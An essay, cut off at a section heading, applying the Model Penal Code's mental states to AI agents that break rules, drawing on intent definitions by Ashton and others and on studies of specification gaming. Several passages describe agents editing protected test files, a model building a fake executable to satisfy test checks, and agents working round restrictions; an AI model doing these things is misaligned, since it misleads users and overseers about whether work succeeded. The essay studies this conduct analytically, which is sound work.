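# Classifying AI rule violations by the mental states of criminal law

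## The Model Penal Code's mental states and the AI behaviour they would sort

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that a crime requires in addition to the forbidden act. Most American states grade it on a scale from the *Model Penal Code*, a statute that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors, published in 1962 for legislatures to adopt. Creim and Burrow (2025), in *The Psychology and the Mens Rea of Purpose (and Goals)*, count thirty states that use the Code's approach, either whole or mixed with older law. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court lists the scale's four mental states in descending order of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Below them is strict liability, under which the actor's state of mind does not count. The mental state can change the crime even when the harm is the same.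 Killing on purpose is murder, killing recklessly is typically manslaughter, and killing negligently is a lesser crime still.

AI systems now present a similar sorting problem. Companies run language models as agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands, reading files and running programs, under rules set by the people who assign the tasks. Agents sometimes break these rules, and whoever finds the breach will want to know whether the agent set out to do the forbidden thing, foresaw it as a side effect, or missed it altogether. Criminal law has a well-developed vocabulary for these distinctions, but people disagree about whether it fits AI. Some think the mental states can be defined for machines, some think only conduct should count, and some think the mental states assume a unified mind, which an AI system may lack.

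The Code does not cover software. It defines an act as a bodily movement, and a person as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. Applying its mental states to a language model is therefore an analogy, limited by how well those states are defined.

### Why the drafters gave up "malice"

According to Scott England's *Default Culpability Requirements*, the only mental requirement in early common law was a guilty mind, and it varied little from one crime to another. Over the centuries, judges attached particular mental states to particular crimes, so that larceny required an intent to steal and arson an intent to burn a dwelling. They also adopted adverbs such as "willfully", "maliciously" and "feloniously", and a distinction between "general intent" and "specific intent" that courts could widen or narrow to reach the result they wanted. The Supreme Court later called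 these terms "overlapping and, frankly, confusing", a description reprinted in H2O's casebook *Model Penal Code*.

The 1997 murder trial *Commonwealth v. Woodward* shows what could go wrong. Prosecutors charged a nanny with murder after the death of a baby whom she had allegedly shaken and thrown to the floor. The crime required "malice", and the judge told jurors to decide this by asking whether a reasonable person, knowing what she knew, would have recognised a substantial risk of death in what she intentionally did. Simons (2003), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, points out that this instruction sounds demanding because it contains the words "intentional" and "known", but it requires only ordinary negligence. Taken literally, it would make a learner driver guilty of murder for intentionally changing lanes on a busy highway, forgetting to check the blind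 spot and causing a fatal crash.

Herbert Wechsler, who led the drafting of the Code, argued in *On Culpability and Crime* (1962) that judicial decisions had too often been imprecise in their analysis and inconsistent in their results, and that the accumulation of such rulings weakened the moral force of a criminal conviction. He also blamed American legislatures, which had written few general provisions on culpability and had often left their meaning unclear. In response, the drafters discarded the old terms and defined four replacements. Bergelson, in *The Depths of Malice*, accepts that the Code made the law clearer but argues that "malice" captured some moral complexity that the four new terms lose.

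### The four definitions

Section 2.02(2) defines each mental state in relation to an element, which is one part of an offence. An element can be conduct (what the actor does), a circumstance (a fact that must hold at the time) or a result (what the conduct brings about). The wording of each definition varies slightly with the kind of element.

| State | Conduct | Circumstance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
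| Purpose | The actor's conscious object is to act in that way | The actor is aware of the circumstance, or believes or hopes that it exists | The actor's conscious object is to cause the result |
| Knowledge | The actor is aware of acting in that way | The actor is aware that the circumstance exists | The actor is aware that the result is practically certain |
| Recklessness | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of acting in that way | The actor consciously disregards such a risk that the circumstance exists | The actor consciously disregards such a risk that the result will follow |
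| Negligence | The actor should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of acting in that way | The actor should be aware of such a risk that the circumstance exists | The actor should be aware of such a risk that the result will follow |

Small lapses do not count as recklessness or negligence. The reckless actor's disregard of the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, and the negligent actor's failure to notice it must be a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. Knowingly taking a justified risk is not reckless either, so a surgeon who operates knowing that the patient may die is not reckless if the operation is justified.

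The line between purpose and knowledge separates what someone is trying to bring about from what they accept as a side effect. In a case from *Who Cares What You Think?* (Sarch 2017), a man burns down a building for the insurance money despite knowing that someone is inside. His conscious object is to destroy the building, not to kill the occupant, since he would collect the same money if the occupant escaped. But if he is practically certain that the occupant will die, he causes the death knowingly.

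Knowledge and recklessness differ largely in the probability involved, and the Code sets no numerical threshold. Simons asks whether "practical certainty" means close to 100% or whether, say, 80% is enough. A separate provision, section 2.02(7), lets awareness of a high probability count as knowledge of a fact, which covers people who deliberately avoid finding out. Recklessness differs from negligence in that the reckless person is aware of the risk. Simons finds this distinction less clear than it looks, because it is uncertain how much consciousness recklessness requires and whether it includes knowledge the person could have recalled with a moment's thought. That uncertainty will matter for language models, which can often state a risk correctly when asked and yet act without mentioning it.

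People do not apply the scale very reliably either. In an early experiment by Severance, Goodman and Loftus, which Creim and Burrow review, participants could tell purpose from negligence, but none of the finer distinctions reached statistical significance. Participants in later studies did better, and their remaining errors were mostly between neighbouring grades. The most common error across these studies is assigning a higher grade than the facts warrant, and there is no obvious reason to expect people to make it less often when they read an AI agent's transcript.

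### A state of mind for each element

Older law tended to require a mental state for the crime as a whole. The Code requires one for each material element, so a person can meet some of an offence's mental-state requirements and not others. England gives the example of a statute that punishes anyone who "damages property of another". The act of damaging is one element (strictly, England notes, several), and the fact that the property belongs to someone else is a separate one. A woman who smashes up a bicycle that she reasonably believes to be hers damages it purposely, but she is not even reckless about whose it is. She is not liable because her mistake means she lacks a mental state that the offence requires, so no special doctrine is needed to excuse her.

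Criminal statutes often name no mental state, and section 2.02(3) then requires at least recklessness. If a law punishes causing bodily harm to a police officer without naming a mental state, the prosecution must show that the defendant was at least reckless about both the harm and the victim's being an officer. The drafters chose recklessness because legislatures usually say so when they want to require purpose or knowledge. They rejected negligence as a default because they considered it an exceptional ground for criminal liability.

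Under section 2.02(5), proof of a higher mental state satisfies a requirement for any lower one. Proof of purpose is therefore enough where an offence requires knowledge, and proof of purpose, knowledge or recklessness is enough where it requires negligence. Without this rule, a defendant charged with a reckless killing could argue that he had not been reckless because he had meant to kill. The ranking also assumes that each state is worse than the one below it, which scholars including Simons have questioned. According to The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *Borden* bases the ranking on the difference between acting deliberately and showing too little concern about a risk of injury.

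Strict liability has only a small place in this scheme. Section 2.05 allows it for "violations", which the Code does not class as crimes and which include offences punishable only by a fine or another civil penalty. The section also allows it for offences outside the Code where the legislature plainly meant to dispense with fault. Even then, a conviction without proof of fault counts only as a violation, unless a later statute provides otherwise. The commentary that the Hawaii State Legislature publishes with its version of these rules says that fault is generally required because without it the law has nothing to deter, correct or incapacitate. It attributes the exception to the many regulatory statutes that rely on penal sanctions.

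England reviewed the codes and case law of twenty-five states that borrowed the Model Penal Code's culpability provisions and found that most had departed from the default rule in ways that undermine it. Without a strong default, courts often impose strict liability when a statute doesn't specify a mental state, which is close to the opposite of what the Code's drafters intended.

### The state of mind must drive the act

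A person who has the required mental state and does the forbidden thing commits a crime only if the two are connected. A legal text, *Temporal Concurrence*, gives the example of a woman who plans to kill a man, never gets the chance, abandons the idea and becomes his friend. Later they go hunting, and she kills him in an accident that isn't her fault. She is not guilty of homicide, because she no longer had a guilty mind when she killed him.

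A mental state must do more than coincide with a voluntary act to make that act criminal. The usual formula, which Sarch takes from a standard treatise, is that the mental state must "actuate" the conduct. Sarch imagines Ted, who wants to bomb a mosque and takes a bribe not to. While still full of hatred, Ted paints his fence. This is a voluntary act, but his hatred does not make it criminal because the painting does not express it. In a second version, Ted cannot get explosives and sprays racist slurs on a public building. He is guilty of that offence, and on Sarch's account his willingness to do something far worse adds nothing to it. Why the person formed the mental state generally does not matter. A thief who hates his victim commits the same offence as a thief who wants money for his child's schooling.

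Legal theorists have not settled what the connection between the mental state and the act consists of. Sugarman (2026), in *Connecting Mens Rea and Actus Reus*, distinguishes theories based on overlap in time, on causation of the right kind, and on certain moral facts, such as the act being wrong because of the state of mind behind it. She argues that none of these is strictly necessary, but that causation is sufficient and overlap in time is not. Sarch, in *Knowledge, Recklessness and the Connection Requirement Between Actus Reus and Mens Rea*, observes that scholars have worked out the connection for intent but paid far less attention to it for knowledge and recklessness. The connection is harder to explain in those cases because an intention to burn a building leads a man to strike the match, whereas his knowledge that someone is inside at most fails to stop him.

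### Two ways of using a loophole

Exploiting loopholes is the AI behaviour that most invites this kind of sorting, but the standard term for it, specification gaming, does not describe a state of mind. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. In one of the paper's examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled the same few blocks indefinitely instead of finishing the race. Nobody had forbidden either manoeuvre, so Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm.

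A more recent paper, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), counts an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. Like the earlier definition, this one can apply regardless of what the system encoded about the designers' wishes.

Strategic circumvention is a narrower idea. A system circumvents a restriction strategically when it represents the restriction as an obstacle and chooses its actions in order to get round it. The restriction must exist, and the system's representation of it must help select the system's actions, much as a guilty mind has to actuate the guilty act. The boat is a case of gaming without circumvention. An agent can also circumvent a restriction without gaming the task, for example by working out a route past a blocked network connection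 and then completing the task exactly as the user hoped.

Some recorded cases look purposeful. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in frontier models, describes an OpenAI model that could not compile a database program. It read the test file, built a fake executable that imitated the expected output, and wrote in its reasoning, "I will read the test file to craft a wrapper that satisfies its checks". This is strong evidence that the model was trying to satisfy the checks, but weaker evidence of circumvention, which would also require that the model encoded a restriction against what it was doing and planned around it.

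The difference matters to safety researchers because it affects which remedy will work. A better specification should fix a problem caused by a careless one, but if a system is treating restrictions as obstacles, a tighter restriction may only change the route it takes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicitly telling models not to exploit particular features of their environment substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. Counting the remaining exploits cannot show whether the models failed to take the instruction into account or took it into account and worked round it, which are different faults.

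The same study does indirectly test whether models exploit loopholes "instinctually", as the paper puts it, or as a purposeful product of reasoning. More reasoning should reduce instinctual exploits, because it gives the model a chance to reconsider, and should increase purposeful ones. All the models tested this way exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases, and every model had at least one setting in which more effort meant fewer exploits. The two Claude models also had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning. I read this as a mixture of both kinds of exploit.

 

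In four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its tasks between 32% and 170% more often than its predecessor. The reasoning-trained versions also wrote more often about what made a task exploitable, though Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues caution that these versions may only be stating what the earlier models left unstated.

### The test folder

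In this invented case, a user asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a program and tells it not to change anything in the "tests" folder, which holds the files that check whether the program works. When the agent finishes, the folder has changed. Here are five versions of the run.

1. Purpose: the agent cannot repair the fault, so it edits the tests to make them pass.
2. Knowledge: the agent repairs the fault and then runs a formatting tool over the whole project, practically certain that the tool will rewrite the test files as well.
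3. Recklessness: the agent notes that a clean-up script might alter the test folder, and runs the script without checking.
4. Negligence: the agent runs the same script and never considers the risk, although the opening lines of the script list the test folder among those it rewrites.
5. Strict liability: the folder has changed, the user counts that as a breach, and nobody examines the agent's state of mind.

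In the first version, the agent's plan fails unless the tests change, whereas in the second the agent would lose nothing if the tool skipped the folder. The third and fourth can involve the same command and the same damage, but differ in whether the risk figured in the agent's processing before it acted. The third also requires the risk to be unjustifiable. An agent with a good reason to run the script and no safer way to do the job might note the same risk and not be reckless. Any of the other four states of mind could lie behind the fifth version, so it is not a further state of mind. Verbs such as "notes" and "considers" are shorthand throughout, and part of the dispute is whether they describe anything real in a language model.

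The user's instruction, like many statutes, specifies no mental state. Under the Code's default of recklessness, it would cover the first three versions but not the fourth. A user who wanted to cover the fourth would have to specify negligence or strict liability, and most users who write such an instruction have probably not thought about which standard they want.

Element analysis complicates the first version. Suppose the agent edits a file on purpose, but a shortcut in the file system hides that the file is in the test folder. The agent has purpose as to the editing but may have no culpable mental state as to the location. The required connection between mental state and act also complicates it. Suppose the agent writes early on that it could simply edit the tests, drops the idea, repairs the program honestly, and then runs a tool that alters the folder because of an unforeseeable bug.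 A reviewer could find an incriminating sentence in the transcript, but the abandoned idea did not lead to the change, just as the abandoned murder plan did not lead to the hunting accident.

Even a clear case of the first version need not be strategic circumvention. One agent might edit the tests because the instruction had dropped out of its processing by the time it got stuck. Another might recognize that the instruction rules out a direct edit and write a script to make the change, so that the edit does not appear under its own name. Both agents change the tests on purpose, but only the second plans around the rule. Whether an agent must know that it is breaking a rule is a separate question from whether it meant to do what the rule forbids.

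Researchers have built experiments close to this example. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. The agents had instructions to follow the specification and not to modify the test file. An episode counted as cheating if the agent edited the file, or if its solution still passed the contradictory test after the researchers restored the originals. That criterion depends only on conduct, as in the fifth version, although the researchers also recorded whether the agent's report disclosed the conflict.

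*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, includes a real run that is harder to classify. While working on Django, a widely used web framework, an agent acknowledged a constraint on the test folder and then created a new test file in it. The agent clearly meant to create the file, but it may have mistakenly thought the constraint protected only existing tests, or it may have understood that the constraint covered new files and created one anyway.

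## The case for defining purpose, knowledge and recklessness for machines

Whether the Django agent broke its constraint on purpose depends on what "on purpose" can mean for a program. One option is a functional definition, which identifies a mental state by its role in producing behaviour. Under such a definition, an agent changes a test file purposely if it aims to change the file, predicts that a certain command will do so, and issues the command for that reason. This definition can be applied without first deciding whether the agent is conscious or could deserve punishment.

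Courts already work in roughly this way, because jurors cannot observe a human defendant's intention either. In *R v Moloney*, an English murder case, the trial judge told the jurors that they could not open up a man's head to see his intent and had to infer it from his words, actions and circumstances. Investigators can often go further with software by putting a copy of the agent back into the situation where it caused the damage, changing one fact, and seeing whether it still does the same thing.

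In *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law* (2020), the computer scientist Hal Ashton says that prosecutors need a definition of intent to establish whether an algorithm intended what it did, and that programmers need one to make sure beforehand that it never intends to break the law. Courts in England and Wales generally leave the meaning of "intent" to the jury's good sense, which doesn't help either group much.

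### Offences that depend on the reason for an act

Developers can ignore an agent's intent when they are preventing conduct that is harmful in itself, but not when they are preventing what Ashton calls "why-crimes", offences in which the conduct is ordinary and only the reason for it is wrong. Companies cut their prices all the time, but Australian competition law forbids some price cuts if the aim is to eliminate a competitor. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, fraud by misrepresentation requires a dishonest false statement by someone who knows that it might be untrue or misleading, and who intends a gain for themselves or a loss to someone else. Without the mental elements, the offence would consist of saying something false, which people do innocently every day.

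Spoofing, a form of market manipulation, shows why it is hard to judge an algorithm's intent. A spoofer places a large order to create a false impression of demand, profits when other traders react, and cancels the order before anyone can accept it. American law defines the offence by the intent to cancel, and the regulator has advised that recklessness is not enough. Suppose a bank trains an algorithm to make money within certain risk limits, and the algorithm starts cancelling almost all its orders. Ashton argues that the cancellation rate does not show whether the algorithm is spoofing, because it may have placed the orders in order to trade. An algorithm that cancels no more often than its rivals might still be spoofing on the few occasions when spoofing is profitable. The relevant test is whether the algorithm does worse, by its own measure of success, when another trader accepts an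 order before it can cancel.

Without a definition of intent for algorithms, nobody may be guilty when a bank's trading algorithm spoofs. The bank never intended to spoof, and the algorithm is not a legal person, so it has committed no crime to which the bank could be an accessory. Ashton worries that this would give companies a reason to hand such work to algorithms. Legislators could ban the conduct whatever the intent, but that would also ban honest cancellations and competitive prices. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) conclude that refusing to identify intent in algorithms makes some existing laws unenforceable, and that offences involving deception are the largest group.

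This argument applies to some of the rules that users give AI agents more than others. "Do not change the test folder" forbids conduct, and a user can check for a breach by comparing files. "Do not mislead me about the results" and "do not try to get round the sandbox" are closer to why-crimes, because whether an agent has broken them depends partly on why it acted. An agent can give a false report by mistake, and it can take an unusual route through a network because the usual one is slow. Anyone who wants to forbid strategic circumvention therefore needs some account of what it means for a machine to act "in order to" get round a restriction.

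Developers may need definitions of purpose, knowledge and recklessness for machines even if no court ever tries an AI system. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to take illegal actions on behalf of the people they serve. An agent built to that standard would have to apply the law of fraud, including its mental elements, to its own conduct. Its developers would therefore need to define whichever of the Code's mental states a particular law uses.

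### Direct intent

Ashton's definitions are for agents that learn their own behaviour, typically by reinforcement learning. Developers reward the software for good outcomes, and it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, through trial and error. Many such agents also have a value function, an estimate of the total future reward from each situation.

In Ashton's first version, an agent directly intends a consequence if it desires or aims at that consequence and chooses an action that can foreseeably cause it. His example is a delivery drone that has to cross a city, drawn as a three-by-three grid, from one corner to the opposite one. The central square is a no-fly zone. The drone flies straight through it because its policy selects the diagonal move and its value function ranks the central square above the other squares within reach. Ashton concludes that the drone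 directly intended to enter the no-fly zone.

In a second version of the example, the drone steers around the no-fly zone, but a gust of wind blows it in. The two flights look alike on a map, but the first drone's value function predicts a journey of 2.8 units, the length of two diagonal moves, while the second's predicts 3.4, the length of the detour. This difference gives an investigator evidence that the second drone was not aiming for the zone.

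The example is less conclusive about the first drone than it looks, because the drone entered the square purposely but its value function does not mark the square as forbidden. In the Code's terms, the drone has purpose as to the conduct but possibly no culpable mental state as to the circumstance that makes it an offence.

Ashton later expanded the definition, and the longer version has four conditions:

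1. Free agency: the agent could have chosen a different action.
2. Knowledge: the agent is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. Foreseeable causality: by the agent's own current estimate, the action can cause the result.
4. Aim: the agent aims at the result or desires it.

The second condition is only that the agent could detect the result. It does not demand practical certainty, which "knowledge" in the Code would require. Under this definition, a coding agent that has no way to find out whether a file has changed cannot intend to change it.

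The third condition is deliberately weak. The action must be able to cause the result, but the result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill his target, and a definition that excluded him would let people go unpunished for attempts that were unlikely to succeed. The condition also uses the agent's own estimate of whether the action could cause the result, even if that estimate is wrong. English courts can convict people of attempting crimes that were in fact impossible, and an agent with a bad model of the world can likewise intend something it has no chance of achieving.

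The fourth condition is the hardest to apply, because "aim" and "desire" are hardly clearer than "intent". If an agent has a value function, an investigator can examine it. For other cases, Ashton proposes that an agent aims at a result if it would have chosen a different action had the original one been unable to produce that result. In the first version of the test-folder case, the agent aimed at changing the test files, because it would have tried something else had they been locked. The agent with the formatting tool did not aim at changing them, because it would have run the tool anyway.

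Direct intent also covers the steps an agent must take to reach its goal. An English court held in 1960 that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. Ashton applies the same reasoning to a video platform whose recommendation algorithm learns to keep people watching by making them angry. If the anger is a necessary step towards longer viewing, the algorithm intends it. Ashton had originally placed intermediate steps one level down, under oblique intent. The later classification suits AI agents better. An agent usually edits a test file as a means to another goal, so the original scheme would have excluded most deliberate rule-breaking from the top grade.

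### Oblique intent

Oblique intent is the English term for the state of mind of someone who foresees a side effect as almost certain and goes ahead. It corresponds roughly to knowledge in the Code. Ashton's mature definition again proceeds by conditions:

1. The agent directly intends some other result by the same action.
2. That other result is not the opposite of the side effect, or of something the side effect requires.
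3. By the agent's own estimate, the side effect is almost certain to follow, either from the action or from the action's success.

The formatting agent meets all of them. It intends to tidy the code, tidy code is not the opposite of altered tests, and it is practically certain that the tool will rewrite the test files. An investigator does not need to find out whether the agent wanted the files to change, or even exactly what it did want. In another of Ashton's drone examples, flying close to a certain skyscraper is an offence, but the drone's value function has no entry for doing so. The drone still obliquely intends to fly close to the skyscraper, because its chosen route goes past it.

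The second condition exempts agents that are trying to prevent the harm. Suppose a surgical robot operates on a patient who will certainly die without the operation and will very probably die during it. If the patient dies, the robot did not obliquely intend the death, even though death was almost certain, because it was trying to save the patient.

The third condition departs from the Code. A man might put a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance money, using a detonator that works one time in ten. He is practically certain that the passengers will die if his plan succeeds, and for Ashton that is enough for knowledge. The Code's wording requires him to be practically certain that his conduct will kill them, which he is not. The difference could matter for AI agents, which often try approaches that will probably fail. An agent might write an exploit that has a small chance of working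 but would almost certainly corrupt a database if it did.

Ashton hopes that oblique intent will stop developers from protecting an agent by keeping it ignorant, but he recognises that the test depends on what the agent knows and that the agent may be unable to represent the prohibited result. A drone whose model of the world has no concept of a skyscraper would fall outside his definition. The Code's rule on deliberate ignorance would not cover the drone either, because its developers left out the concept, so the drone never had a suspicion that it could avoid confirming.

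Both direct and oblique intent can depend on circumstances. In another drone example, the policy sends the drone round the no-fly zone in fine weather and through it in rain. Ashton says this drone conditionally intends to enter the zone. A trained policy pairs situations with actions, so almost everything a learned agent intends is conditional in this sense. A safety test run only on dry days would miss the offence. Courts have disagreed about whether a conditional intention is enough for a conviction. In *Holloway v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court found that it was enough to convict a carjacker who said he would have killed the drivers only if they had refused to hand over their keys.

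Ashton's definitions have a gap even at this second level. The Code's "knowledge" covers circumstances as well as results, such as knowing that a file belongs to the test folder, but Ashton mostly assumes that an agent knows its circumstances. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch come closer to filling the gap in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They suggest that a system knows a fact if it treats the fact as practically certain, and that an investigator could infer its intentions from actions that make an outcome more likely. Like Ashton's definitions, their suggestions concern purpose and knowledge.

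### Recklessness and negligence

Ashton discusses the two lower levels but does not define either of them for algorithms. A developer can forbid intentional harm by referring only to the agent's aims and predictions. Forbidding reckless harm also requires a standard for which risks are unreasonable. That standard can't be a single probability, because a 0.5% chance of breaking a window may be acceptable when the same chance of killing someone is not. The agent therefore needs a ranking of how bad different outcomes are and a benchmark for unreasonable risk, which may change over time.

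Repetition makes the benchmark harder to set. If an agent takes a 0.5% risk once, the harm will probably not happen. If copies of it take the same risk a thousand times independently, the chance of harm happening at least once is above 99%. A human employee may never face the same decision a thousand times, so standards developed for individual people give little guidance on whether each decision was reasonable.

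A functional definition could cover part of recklessness. For the third version of the test-folder case, it could require that the agent predicted a substantial risk and went ahead anyway. The Code also requires that the risk be unjustifiable and that disregarding it be a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct. Someone outside the system has to judge those two requirements, because they are not facts about the agent's processing.

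Negligence leaves even less to define, because it consists of the absence of a prediction that the agent should have made. A finding of negligence therefore depends almost entirely on an outside standard, and Ashton leaves open whether that standard should be a reasonable person or a reasonable algorithm. He does see an advantage in the lower grades, since a court would have to establish less about what the algorithm believed. But the functional approach is most developed for purpose, less so for knowledge, and only partly worked out for recklessness, even though many accidents with AI agents may turn out to involve ignored risks rather than hostile aims.

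### What the agent would have done if the outcome were secure

Ashton tests for an aim by considering what the agent would do if the result were impossible. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner propose a related test in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They use a causal model, which represents how the variables in a situation depend on one another, together with the agent's probabilities and its utilities, or numerical preferences over outcomes. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed regardless of what it did.

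For example, suppose a coding agent values passing tests at 10 and subtracts 1 for the effort of editing the test file. If the tests would otherwise fail, editing yields 9 and doing nothing yields 0, so the agent edits the file. If the tests were going to pass anyway, editing would still yield 9 but doing nothing would yield 10, so the agent would leave the file alone. Since it edits only when the tests would otherwise fail, it does so in order to make them pass.

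The result is different for the formatting agent. Suppose it values tidy code at 3 and loses 1 by running the tool, so running the tool yields 2 and not running it yields 0. If something else were going to rewrite the test files anyway, the agent would still gain 2 by running the tool. Guaranteeing the side effect doesn't change what the agent does, so the agent did not intend it.

The test for intention needs an extra step when an action has several motives. An agent might run a script that both makes the software tests pass and silences a warning, when either benefit alone would have been worth the effort. If one benefit were already guaranteed, the agent would still run the script for the other, so a simple version of the test would imply that it intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would change the agent's choice if all of them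 were guaranteed. Here that set contains both benefits, so the agent intends both. They also compare the action with a specified set of alternatives, which can be as simple as not acting.

Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors develop the same approach for AI agents in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). They use causal models that include an agent's decisions and utilities, and they apply the definition to reinforcement learning agents and language models by observing their behaviour. In practice, an investigator could copy the coding environment, arrange for the tests to pass already, and see whether the agent still edits them. But if the agent edited them because it hadn't noticed they were already passing, the experiment would wrongly suggest that passing the tests had not been its aim.

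Both causal accounts cover purpose, including intended means, but treat side effects as unintended, however certain they are. Under these accounts, Sarch's arsonist does not intend the occupant's death. He does not cause it purposely under the Code either, but the Code has a lower grade that covers him. A scheme based only on intention has no such grade, so Ashton has extended the causal approach to oblique intent.

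### The intention quotient

Some older AI programs had explicit data structures for their beliefs, desires and intentions, so a reader of the code could find out what the program intended. Learned agents have no such structures. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) propose measuring evidence of intention by comparing what an agent did with what it could have done.

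They model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical description of a set of possible situations, called states, with the actions available to the agent and the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. For a given state and outcome, a program calculates the highest and lowest probability of eventually reaching the outcome under any policy in a comparison set. It also calculates the probability under the agent's actual policy. The intention quotient is the agent's position between the two extremes:

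intention quotient = (agent's probability − lowest probability) ÷ (highest probability − lowest probability)

Suppose the lowest achievable probability of a collision is 0.10, the highest is 0.90, and the agent's behavior makes it 0.74. The agent has raised the probability by 0.64 above the minimum, out of a possible 0.80, so its quotient is 0.64/0.80 = 0.8. The quotient would be 0 if the agent had minimized the probability of a collision and 1 if it had maximized it.

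Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the denominator the scope of agency, because it measures how much the agent's choices could affect the outcome. If the extremes were 0.10 and 0.15 and the agent's probability were 0.14, the quotient would again be 0.8, but the agent could have made little difference. The method therefore gives a verdict only when the scope of agency is large enough.

In the paper's case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The researchers count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence of the opposite, provided that the scope of agency is at least 0.5. On the original run, the car scored 0.73 with a scope of 0.18, which was too little control to support a conclusion. The researchers then varied the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution and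 the presence of the truck. Over 21 versions, the car's quotient rose to 0.86 and its scope to 0.52, which counted as evidence that it was trying to hit the pedestrian. A second car scored 0.14, which counted as evidence that it was not. A third was still at around 0.53 after 100 versions, so the result was inconclusive.

Even a quotient of 1 would not prove intent. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only "incomplete evidence", because their method does not reveal what the agent believes, and an agent that intends an outcome must believe that its actions will help to bring it about. Cano Córdoba (2025) later adds, in *Towards Responsible AI*, that an agent acting at random might behave the same way by chance. Conversely, an agent that intends an outcome may score below 1 because its training stopped too early, it is balancing several goals, or it learned in an environment slightly different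 from the real one.

The quotient has a more serious limit for grading, which the test-folder case shows. Suppose the outcome is a change to the folder, which the agent could either avoid completely or make certain. The agent scores 1 whether it edits the tests on purpose, runs the formatting tool knowing that it will change the folder, or runs the clean-up script without noticing that it rewrites the folder. The quotient cannot separate purpose from knowledge or negligence in these runs because the agent chose an action that made the change certain in all three. It provides evidence relevant to purpose, but the investigator still has to rule out the other explanations.

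The quotient is also hard to reconcile with Ashton's point about long shots. An assassin who takes the best shot available, with a 2% chance of hitting his target, has a quotient of 1 and a scope of agency of 0.02. He plainly intends to kill, but the method couldn't be used to determine this from that scene alone. Varying the scene, for example by moving him closer to the target, might help.

Applying this to a language-model agent would require a lot of approximation. The method needs a correct model of everything relevant in the environment, and the case study had about 120,000 states. Nobody has a complete list of the states a coding agent could reach on a real computer, so an investigator would have to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs. The thresholds are also a matter of choice, and Cano Córdoba suggests adapting them to the standard of proof, which is higher for a criminal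 conviction than for a civil claim.

### Agents that act from something like habit

Many of these definitions assume that an agent predicts the consequences of its actions, but some successful agents don't. A model-based agent uses a model of the world to predict the result of each action. A model-free agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, and after training it looks up the answer. Ashton and Franklin compare this to "System 1", Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking, which he contrasts with slow, analytical "System 2". They caution that psychologists dispute the distinction even for people.

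The comparison suggests that a model-free agent might be like a sleepwalker, and so unable to act intentionally. Criminal law recognises a defence of automatism for people who were unaware of what they were doing, and it has excused some people for acts in their sleep that would otherwise have been crimes. Ashton and Franklin raise this possibility without endorsing it, and remark that automatism seems to fall outside the two-systems account. They think provocation, where a person momentarily and reasonably loses control, is a closer match to System 1. Provocation is typically a defence only to murder, and it reduces culpability without removing it.

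Habit is a better comparison than sleepwalking. A commuter who walks to the station without thinking about the route is still going there intentionally. Ashton and Franklin draw on philosophers who hold that people can act intentionally without deliberating first. They also apply the legal theorist Antony Duff's definition, under which a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward for the outcome can stand in for wanting it. The agent's training can stand in for acting on a belief, since the agent came to choose the action more often because it tended to produce the reward. Ashton and Franklin admit that they may be stretching "belief" too far, since the agent cannot predict what will happen next. They conclude that psychology and law do not rule out intent in a model-free agent, as long as the investigator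 considers the agent together with the environment in which it learned.

That condition has a drawback because it places part of the intention in the agent's training history, which the agent can neither consult nor report. Ashton and Franklin accept that such an agent cannot explain its own actions and that an instruction such as "do not lie" would be hard to communicate to it. A mental state that the agent cannot use to follow a rule does not closely match the Code's "conscious object".

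Language-model agents are more than simple lookup systems of this kind, and many write out a plan before they act. But the habit argument may still apply to some of their behaviour, such as the loophole exploits, made without any reasoning, that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues recorded in two Claude models. If training had made those exploits automatic, an investigator who looked for a plan might find none, and evidence from the model's internals would become more important.

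According to Ashton, most people would say that a model-free program that plays Pac-Man intends to finish each level, although it only reacts to what is on the screen. Courts can judge such programs by an objective standard, which does not depend on what the program foresaw. If they don't, Ashton argues, some designs may never count as intending to break the law, and their owners may also be safe from prosecution.

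## The case for ignoring mental states and judging conduct alone

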